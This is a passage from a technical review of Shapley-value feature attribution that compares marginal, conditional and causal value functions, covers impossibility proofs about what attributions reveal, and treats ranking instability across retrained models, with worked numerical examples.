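It keeps the known values and copies the rest from a random case, whether or not the two parts fit together. The causal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

It sets the known features from outside, in the world, and lets the change carry through to whatever they cause.

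Suppose a model takes flu status and temperature as inputs, and only the temperature, 39.3°C, is known. The conditional version fills in flu status from patients with that temperature, most of whom have flu. The marginal version uses the flu status of a random patient. The causal version does the same, because raising a patient's temperature does not cause flu. If we instead know only that the patient has flu, the conditional and causal versions both fill in a temperature of around 39°C, the causal version because flu causes fever. The marginal version still uses a random patient's temperature.

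The names can mislead readers. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls marginal Shapley values "interventional" and mentions "observational" as another name for conditional ones. Both marginal and causal Shapley values involve an intervention, but the marginal version intervenes on the model's input and the causal version on the real-world feature that the input represents.

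### A feature and its copy

Let X₁ be 1 if a switch is on and 0 if it is off, with equal chance, and let X₂ be 1 if the lamp it controls is lit and 0 if it is not. The lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on. One model outputs X₁, and another outputs X₂. We explain the case where the switch is on, so both models output 1. The value v is 0.5, the average output, when neither feature is known and 1 when both are known, so each model's attributions always sum to the difference, 0.5.

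| Model | Value function | v, only X₁ known | v, only X₂ known | Attribution to X₁ | Attribution to X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = X₁ | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f = X₁ | Marginal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f = X₁ | Causal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f = X₂ | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f = X₂ | Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| f = X₂ | Causal | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the model that reads the switch, the conditional version splits the credit equally. If the lamp is lit, the switch must be on, so whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25. Under the marginal version, the lamp's state does not affect the value filled in for the switch, so the switch gets the whole 0.5 in either order. The causal version gives the same result, because lighting the lamp from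 outside, say with a battery, does not move the switch.

For the model that reads the lamp, the marginal attributions swap places and the conditional ones stay the same. The causal version now gives the switch 0.25, because turning the switch on lights the lamp, which raises the output by 0.5 if the switch comes first. Lighting the lamp directly has the same effect if the lamp comes first.

The two conditional rows match because the conditional version averages f over cases that occur in the population, and the two models agree on all of those cases. Therefore, no conditional Shapley value can show which of the two columns a model uses.

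Conditional attributions change less when features are more weakly correlated. Chen and colleagues simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and explained its output at (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. A correlation of 0.5 between x₂ and x₃ changes the conditional attributions to 1, 2.25 and 2.75, and they approach 1, 2.5 and 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. The marginal attributions remain 1, 2 and 3.

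### The case for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues use the model that reads only X₁ as their main example against the conditional version. They consider it wrong to give half the credit to a feature the model ignores. Their argument relies on distinguishing true features from the model's inputs. Changing one input in the computer leaves the others as they were, so they argue for the marginal formula, in which the unknown inputs keep their natural joint distribution and are not conditioned on the known ones.

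Contrary to the usual account of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right quantity. In their view, researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately are moving away from that quantity. Janzing and colleagues also note that the SHAP software's method for decision trees has since changed to the marginal version.

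Their numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. For linear models, they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its difference from its mean, and found that marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones in both simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so someone who thinks correlated features should share credit would reject both the definition and the result.

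Sundararajan and Najmi explain why Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who never adds anything to the value function v. In the conditional version, v depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature correlated with X₁ can change v even when the model is f = X₁. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on 442 patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a certain feature could wrongly conclude from these values that the model uses it.

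Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces every missing feature with its value in one chosen baseline case, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for it. Averaging its attributions over baselines drawn from the population gives the marginal version. They prefer the single-baseline version because averaging can treat interchangeable features differently. For example, if f = X₁ + X₂ and each feature is 1 or 2, with X₁ equal to 2 in 90% of cases and X₂ in 20%, then the averaged attributions at (2, 2) are 0.1 for X₁ and 0.8 for X₂. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply, sensibly, that the value further from its mean does more to move the output away from the average, which is what the attribution is supposed to measure.

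### The case for the conditional version

Chen and colleagues defend both marginal and conditional Shapley values, for different purposes. They call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data", and they test each on a problem they thought suited it.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares marginal and conditional Shapley values using a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. The experiment ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the population mean in that order, and measured the fall in the predicted log odds of default. The marginal ranking produced much larger falls than the conditional one. The test favors the marginal ranking because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear, and a feature's marginal attribution in a linear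 model equals the fall in output when that feature is set to its mean. The result therefore confirms what marginal Shapley values measure, but it is weaker evidence about real applicants, who usually cannot change one feature in isolation.

Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the list than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also credit genes that the Lasso dropped. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, although a gene that merely correlates with an active one gets credit too. They also found that an Elastic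 Net, a regression that keeps correlated features together, spreads the credit within the model itself, so marginal values can reflect it.

Chen and colleagues also see a use for giving credit to features absent from the model. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit under conditional Shapley values, and the importance of the other features fell. A similar calculation could reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic that its developers had removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can find stand-ins too. An auditor also cannot use the conditional value to determine whether the model uses the protected characteristic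 or only its stand-in, because the value is the same in both cases.

The conditional version is also hard to calculate, because each of the 2ⁿ sets of known features has its own conditional distribution to estimate. Using only exact matches in the training data fails when features are continuous. If no other case shares any of the values in x, then as soon as one feature is known, the only matching case is x itself. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Counting near matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

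Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the attributions are estimated perfectly. Suppose A and B are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model outputs their product. At A = B = 1, each gets 0.375. Adding a feature C that always equals B leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises A's attribution to 0.417 and gives B and C 0.167 each.

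The change occurs because A contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after B or C. With two features, A comes first in half of the orders, but with three it comes first in only a third. B's attribution falls by more than half, and B and C together receive less than B did alone. If B is a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking copy, two auditors of the same model can get different attributions for B just because only one included C.

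### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version avoids that problem by running the model on combinations that may be impossible. To calculate v with only the switch known, it keeps the switch on and takes the lamp's state from a random case, so half the inputs have the switch on and the lamp dark. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset with an engineered feature X₃ = X₁X₂. When the marginal version fixes X₁ and X₂ and draws X₃ from another case, X₃ almost certainly won't equal X₁X₂. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) found in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that, on census data, the marginal version can combine a marital status of "never married" with the relationship "husband".

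These off-distribution inputs can determine the whole result. The two models in the switch example give different outputs only when the switch and the lamp disagree, which never happens, so the entire difference between their marginal attributions comes from impossible inputs. This is harmless when the model is a known formula. But training a neural network on such data doesn't constrain its output for a lit lamp with the switch off, so that output could be almost anything. Because the explanation depends on behaviour that never appears in ordinary cases, someone can make a model look fairer than it is. Tests that remove features from an input have the same problem.

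Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is sometimes relevant, however. When a bulb burns out, the output changes for the model that reads the lamp but not for the one that reads the switch. Marginal attributions reveal this difference in advance, but conditional attributions cannot. This defence works for correlations that might break after a developer releases the model, but not for impossible combinations of features, such as a husband who has never married.

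Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22, because each version has a serious fault that the other was meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues reply that this is not a flaw in Shapley values, since each version answers a sensible question. Their reply resolves the apparent contradiction, but both faults remain in practice. If a bank rightly chooses the marginal version, its attributions can still depend on how the model scores impossible applicants. A biologist who rightly chooses the conditional version still gets different attributions after adding a redundant gene.

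### Adding causal knowledge

Neither version uses the fact that the switch controls the lamp. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values use such facts by averaging only over the orders in which known causes are added before their effects, with the conditional value function applied within each order. They give up Shapley's symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for equally informative features, but keep the others. In the switch example, only the order with the switch first remains, so the switch gets 0.5 and the lamp gets 0, whichever of the two the model uses.

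Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial causal order. Frye and colleagues consider a complete causal model infeasible for most machine learning datasets, which often have hundreds or thousands of features, and note that methods for discovering causal graphs from data perform very unevenly. In their main example, a neural network used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, race and native country to come before the eight other features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They also describe the opposite policy, which puts effects before their causes, for users who want explanations in terms of immediate causes.

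In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) keep every feature order and change the value function instead. They explicitly decline to distinguish the features in the world from the model's inputs, the distinction that led Janzing and colleagues to the marginal version. Their causal value function also divides each attribution into two parts. The direct part comes from replacing a feature's unknown value with its actual value while the other unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect part comes from the resulting change in the distribution of those other features. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects. For the model that reads the lamp, the switch's 0.25 is entirely indirect and the lamp's 0.25 is entirely direct.

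Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal, asymmetric and causal Shapley values with a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explain the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season, and causal values divide it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this division more natural and cite psychological theories of how people judge causes, but they leave it to future user studies to confirm that it helps users.

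Their method requires a partial causal order. Where the order of some correlated features is unknown, the user must also say whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause, because setting one feature changes the others only in the first case. For the bicycle model, the researchers placed the date-related features before the weather and assumed that temperature, wind and humidity influence one another. The probabilities still have to be estimated from data, so the method has the same estimation problems as the conditional version.

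Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) argue in *Shapley Flow* that when features share credit, a cause gets less merely because the feature list also includes something further down the causal chain. They use an example from Judea Pearl in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both wet the pavement. A model predicts whether the pavement is slippery from the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric Shapley values give the season all the credit, while causal Shapley values divide it among the season, the sprinkler and the wet pavement.

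Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. When an arrow is removed, its target keeps receiving the source's baseline value. The arrow's credit is the average effect of adding it, taken over the permitted sequences of updates. Credits must sum to the same total across any line that separates the original causes from the model's output. For the model that reads the lamp, the arrows from switch to lamp and from lamp to output each receive a credit of 0.5. Neither feature loses credit to the other, but adding up credits along a path would count the same effect twice. Shapley Flow requires a causal graph over all the inputs, whereas the method of Frye and colleagues requires only a partial order.

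All of these methods explain the model's output. Do-Shapley values, which Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proposed in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-Interventions* (2022), can be used to explain the real outcome Y, with the value function

v(S) = E[ Y | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

If a switch turns on a lamp, and Y is whether the room is bright enough to read in, the switch and the lamp each keep the same do-Shapley value whichever one a model uses to predict Y. The values therefore describe the room rather than the model. To calculate them, the user needs a causal graph that includes the outcome and any hidden common causes. Even when the full causal structure is known, some effects of interventions cannot be calculated from observational data, as Heskes and colleagues point out. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) aims to make the calculation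 easier when the effects can be determined. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

### When the assumed graph is wrong

If the causal assumptions are wrong, the attributions are wrong too. Suppose an analyst has only a spreadsheet of switch and lamp readings and has to guess the causal structure. Each cell in the table gives the attributions to X₁ and X₂, in that order.

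| Assumed structure | Asymmetric, f = X₁ | Asymmetric, f = X₂ | Causal, f = X₁ | Causal, f = X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch causes lamp | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Lamp causes switch | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

Reversing the arrow moves all the asymmetric credit from one feature to the other. It also removes the switch's causal credit in the model that uses the lamp, so a reader would wrongly conclude that flipping the switch could not affect the prediction. Shapley Flow would lead to the same error, because the switch's credit would fall from 0.5 to 0.

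The analyst could not detect a wrong causal structure from the attributions or the data. Every pair of attributions sums to 0.5, so completeness holds under all three structures, and all three predict the same data, in which the readings always match. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with four structures that produce the same data distribution: a chain, its reverse, a hidden common cause and mutual influence. Telling them apart takes an experiment or outside knowledge. An analyst who has neither can at least calculate the attributions under each plausible structure and report how much they vary.

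Asymmetric Shapley values can change when the user declares an order between two features, even if neither influences the other. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the user declares that X₁ comes before X₂, the asymmetric values become 0 for X₁ and ½ for X₂, although the data and the model are the same. Causal Shapley values remain at ¼ each, and Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend asymmetric values only where there is a clear order in time. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation of the asymmetric approach.

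A correct causal graph does not remove the off-distribution problem either. To calculate v with only the lamp known, the causal version turns the lamp on by intervention, which leaves the switch off half the time. Both this version and the marginal one therefore evaluate the model on a lit lamp with the switch off, a combination absent from its training data.

### The choice in working systems

These causal methods have had little effect on the systems examined in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared eight versions of Shapley values for models that assess risks such as fraud and credit default. It left out the causal versions because the assumptions and extra models they need are often incompatible with systems that must respond in milliseconds. The eight included the marginal and conditional versions and several with fixed baselines.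 Another drew each missing feature independently, which breaks the correlations among the missing features as well as their links to the known ones.

They trained networks of the same kind to produce all eight sets of attributions, so that differences would come from the value functions and not from the approximations in different software packages. No value function did best on every measure. A baseline of zeros did best on a common test of faithfulness, but its feature rankings disagreed with those from versions that draw on the data. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, none of the eight made the reviewers' decisions more accurate. A chart labelled "SHAP values" in such a system may therefore come from any of several value functions, and readers need to know which one to interpret the bars.

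## Proofs of what attributions cannot reveal about a model

A reader who knows exactly which value function produced a set of SHAP values may still be unable to tell how a small change in one feature would affect the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to later work. As an example of drawing such conclusions from attributions, they cite a study of eligibility criteria in cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, the study's measure of patient survival.

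### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the attributions as evidence in a statistical test. The user has one case x, one feature, and two rival hypotheses about how the output responds when that feature moves by up to δ while the others stay fixed. An applicant who wants recourse needs to know whether raising or lowering the feature increases the output. An auditor looking for a spurious feature needs to know whether the output stays constant or changes by at least ε. The user sees only the attributions and applies a possibly randomized rule to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis.

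Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. According to the theorem, no rule that uses complete and linear attributions can beat this kind of guessing:

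specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A single training case outside that range is enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour under test inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not. A linear model's attributions do reveal its slope as long as x differs from the baseline average.

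An example with one feature contains most of the proof. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the case be x = 1, and let the baseline be √0.6 or −√0.6 with equal chance. The output at x = 1 is 0. Over the baseline, x² is always 0.6 and x averages 0, so the average output is 0.6. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, whichever method the user chooses. Yet the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x raises the output. Two other models have the same output at x = 1 and the same attribution:

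| Model | Behaviour near x = 1 | Average over the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | Rises, slope 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 − 0.6x | Falls, slope −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0 if x ≥ 0.9, otherwise ⅔(0.9 − x) | Flat | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The last model is built like those in the general proof. To the left of the region near x = 1, where the baseline lies, the model is a straight line. Changing the steepness of that line changes the average over the baseline, and therefore the attribution, but not the model's behaviour near x = 1. Replacing ⅔ with 2 makes the attribution −1.8, and replacing ⅔ with 0 makes the attribution 0. The same adjustment works for a model that rises or falls near x, so any local behaviour can go with any attribution. For inputs with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature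 case.

For any two hypotheses, there are two models with identical attributions, one satisfying each hypothesis. A rule that uses only the attributions must therefore reject the first hypothesis with the same probability r for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, so the two sum to at most 1.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and does not depend on a baseline. The gradient's values in the table, 1, −0.6 and 0, are correct for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough δ, a gradient-based test can distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one with perfect specificity and sensitivity, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

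### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem is about how each rule performs on its worst model, so it shows that attributions alone offer no guarantee, but not that they carry no information in practice. Nobody trains a network to make its attributions misleading, and a rule that fails on a few contrived functions may work well on ordinary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the worst-case standard by arguing that classical statistics also requires a test to work for every model under consideration, and that their construction produces infinitely many bad pairs.

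They also consider the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models whenever the baseline average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. With n = 2 and equally weighted baseline values of ±√0.6, the signs differ for every a between 0.5 and 2.5, which covers 30% of the models. However, the proof assumes that the baseline average of x itself is zero, a condition missing from the stated result. A single baseline value of √0.6 meets the stated condition, but the signs then differ for only about 2% of the models. The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline and cannot establish how often attributions mislead in practice.

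Their experiments, which bear more directly on that question, used eight standard datasets: five tables (wine, credit approval, chess, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image collections. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test cases. To measure how the output actually responded to a feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the case with that feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, they treated an attribution above a cut-off as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. In the spurious-feature task, they treated an absolute attribution above a cut-off as a prediction that the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 cut-offs for each task to trace the trade-off between specificity and sensitivity.

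SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On image data, all the methods performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, which would make the gradient at one point a better guide to how the model behaves around it.

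The recourse results are weaker evidence than they look, because SHAP would fail this test even on a linear model. If f = 2x and the average x is 0, a case at x = −1 has a SHAP value of −2. Under the test, this counts as a prediction that raising x lowers the output, when it actually raises it. Dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its average would correct the error. The same error may partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, the average in the tabular data, since no feature can lie below its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the test because earlier papers use attributions this way, so the results still count against that practice. The poor results on spurious features are harder to dismiss, because that test ignores signs.

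### Changing the feature and running the model again

Someone who wants to know how a feature affects the output nearby can simply change it and see. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this when the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. A change of size ε then has to extend over a stretch of values, so randomly chosen values have a fair chance of landing in it. They give a specificity of 1 and, after n runs of the model, a sensitivity of

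1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If the output changes only at the very end of the range, it takes about eleven runs. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs at the same values of L, ε and δ.

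Even so, attribution does not necessarily take less computation. To compute SHAP values for the tables, Bilodeau and colleagues combined 500 sampled sets of features with 100 background cases, whereas they found the truth about each feature with 20 runs. The direct approach requires the user to decide beforehand which change matters. An attribution chart can be made without that decision, but by the theorem it may fail to answer the question the user eventually asks.

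### Weight on features that cannot change the prediction

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reach a similar conclusion using logic. A set of features is sufficient (in their terms, a weak abductive explanation) if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

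One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features. It outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the case (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees that output, and every other sufficient set contains both of these features, so x₃ is irrelevant. To calculate SHAP values, suppose that all eight inputs are equally likely:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | ½ |
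| x₁ = 1 | ½ |
| x₂ = 0 | ¼ |
| x₃ = 1 | ¾ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | ½ |
| x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | ½ |
| All three | 0 |

Averaging each feature's contribution over the six possible orders gives −0.25 for x₁, −0.375 for x₂ and +0.125 for x₃. The irrelevant feature, x₃, gets half as much weight as x₁ in absolute value, although changing x₃ alone has no effect on the output, and changing it together with one other feature has the same effect as changing that other feature alone.

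A more recent example reverses the ranking. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a tree with two yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. The input to be explained is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known and 1.25 when only x₂ is known. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25. These changes cancel, so the SHAP value of x₁ is zero, while that of x₂ is 0.25. Yet changing x₂ at this input has no effect, and changing x₁ raises the output to 1.5.

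*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, in functions of any number of yes-or-no variables, an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make the argument with a four-feature decision tree. Létoffé and colleagues extend it to continuous functions of real-valued features, which answers the objection that the problem arises only in artificial yes-or-no models. All of these examples use exact Shapley values, so better approximation would not help. Approximation adds further errors. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's output with exact values, the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

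### Whether defenders of SHAP must accept this definition

A defender of SHAP can reasonably reject relevance as the standard. Relevance concerns which features guarantee the output at this input, while SHAP compares the output with an average. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 in the tree should expect an output of 1.25 instead of 0.75, and SHAP counts this difference. The example also violates none of Shapley's axioms, since none implies that a feature with a Shapley value of zero has no effect.

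Relevance also has drawbacks as a measure of importance. A feature that could change the prediction for one input in a million is just as relevant as one that could change it for half of all inputs. A guarantee must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur, so an applicant who could not exist can make a feature relevant.

But the defender still has to give up a common way of reading the numbers. Huang and Marques-Silva follow earlier work in taking a value of zero to mean no contribution to the prediction, and a user who reads the chart that way will pick out the one feature of the tree that makes no difference. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that appeals to its use in discoveries published in leading journals, and they point out that popularity does not remove the error. Their conclusion that researchers should reassess the most significant findings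 obtained with SHAP goes beyond the proofs, which use constructed functions to show that a misleading ranking is possible. Huang and Marques-Silva report that such rankings are not uncommon among the functions they examined, but this does not establish how common they are in models trained on real data. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk by Marques-Silva (2026), goes further and calls rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP a "myth".

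### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. The three-feature classifier then has scores of ½, ½ and 0, and the tree has scores of 1 and 0. A feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also make sense for classes such as "cat" and "dog", which have no numerical average.

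This value function treats all insufficient sets alike, even if some come much closer to a guarantee than others. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) addressed this in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* by counting adversarial examples. Here, an adversarial example is an input that receives a different prediction after a minimal set of features changes. Fixing a feature rules out every adversarial example that requires it to change, and a feature scores higher the more of these examples it rules out.

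In their example, any two of the three features are sufficient, so the sufficiency scores are ⅓ each. But one adversarial example changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Shapley's formula splits each of these counts equally between the two features, so up to a common scale, feature 1 gets 2.5, feature 2 gets 1.5 and feature 3 gets 3. This ranking has a definite meaning in terms of how easily the prediction could change, although it still weights impossible inputs the same as likely ones.

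Neither score can distinguish a bank that requires both of two features from a bank that requires either one. For an applicant who has both, each feature gets ½ whichever rule the bank uses, as it did with ordinary Shapley values. The minimal sufficient sets do differ, because the first bank has one set containing both features and the second has two sets with one feature each. An applicant would learn more from these sets than from scores computed from them.

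Computing a guarantee is also hard for large models. According to Marques-Silva, by 2022 a minimal sufficient set was quick to find for decision trees, but the methods were ineffective in practice for neural networks. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample. If the sample is a training set with continuous features, exact matching can fail as it does for conditional Shapley values. Each feature then counts as sufficient on its own by default, and all features get the same score.

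Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to an image network. They scored the overlap between the two feature rankings from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but their table shows a mean overlap of 0.84 for a classifier of irises, 0.70 for another small problem and 0 for handwritten digits. The comparison shows that the choice of value function can change the ranking a great deal, but it cannot show which ranking is better because it includes no independent measure of importance.

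### Rankings that change when developers retrain a model

The proofs so far concern a single fixed model. When features are correlated, retraining with a new random seed can produce a model that predicts equally well but relies on different features. The switch and the lamp are the extreme case, since marginal attribution gives all the credit to whichever one the model uses.

Some training methods make this more likely than others. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree may use one of them by chance, which leaves less for the other to explain. The Lasso tends to keep one such feature and drop the other. A random forest trains its trees independently, so over many trees the two features tend to get similar credit.

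*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), turns this into a theorem about rankings of global importance. It calls a ranking faithful if it agrees with the attributions of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.) If feature j is more important than feature k in one model's attributions and less important in another's, no ranking can have all three properties. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it disagrees with the attributions of one of them.

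The proof is correct, but it adds little to its premise that the two models disagree. Caraker and colleagues derive this premise from symmetry. If two features play exactly the same role in producing the data, swapping them in a good model yields an equally good model with the attributions swapped. This argument holds for interchangeable features, provided that the model did not already give them equal importance, but it does not extend to every correlated pair. The preprint uses income and the debt-to-income ratio to illustrate its claim that the order is a "coin flip", but these features are not interchangeable, and one may predict default better in every retrained model.

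Several other claims in the preprint need correcting. Caraker and colleagues write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both properties, and their theorem is about methods that have both. The preprint also contradicts itself about ties. Caraker and colleagues claim in one proposition that two correlated features have exactly equal importance with probability zero, though they admit that their argument is informal. In another, they use a simplified account of boosting and give a probability of (m − 2)/m for an exact tie between two features in a group of m, or 60% in a group of five.

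The simplified account fits their own measurements poorly. It predicts that at a correlation of 0.95, boosted trees will use the dominant feature about ten times as often as its partner, but in their experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. They verified 305 theorems with Lean, a program that checks whether conclusions follow from the axioms, but not whether the axioms describe how boosting works. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, a figure that comes from their own survey and has not yet been peer reviewed.

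The phenomenon was known before the preprint from peer-reviewed research on the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. In 2019, Fisher and colleagues examined how much a feature's importance can vary across such models. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues studied what these models agree on and, as the preprint acknowledges, observed that the resulting rankings are only partial, ordering some pairs of features but not others. The preprint's theorem clearly explains why, but the advice to report only the comparisons on which good models agree does not depend on it.

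A change in the order of features can also look more serious than it is. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. When both features are one standard deviation above average, marginal SHAP assigns them 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. Conditional SHAP assigns them 0.55 and 0.45 for the first model and 0.45 and 0.55 for the second. The order reverses in both versions, but only the marginal values show a large difference in which feature the models use.

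Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute SHAP values of many independently trained models, a method they call DASH. They report that with 25 or more models, the order of two features reverses less than 1% of the time, while interchangeable features tie. The average suits a scientist who wants to know which features tend to matter for a prediction problem. A bank that uses only one of the 25 models needs that model's own attributions, because the average may assign importance to a feature that played no part in the bank's decisions.

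## Tests on models whose important features are known

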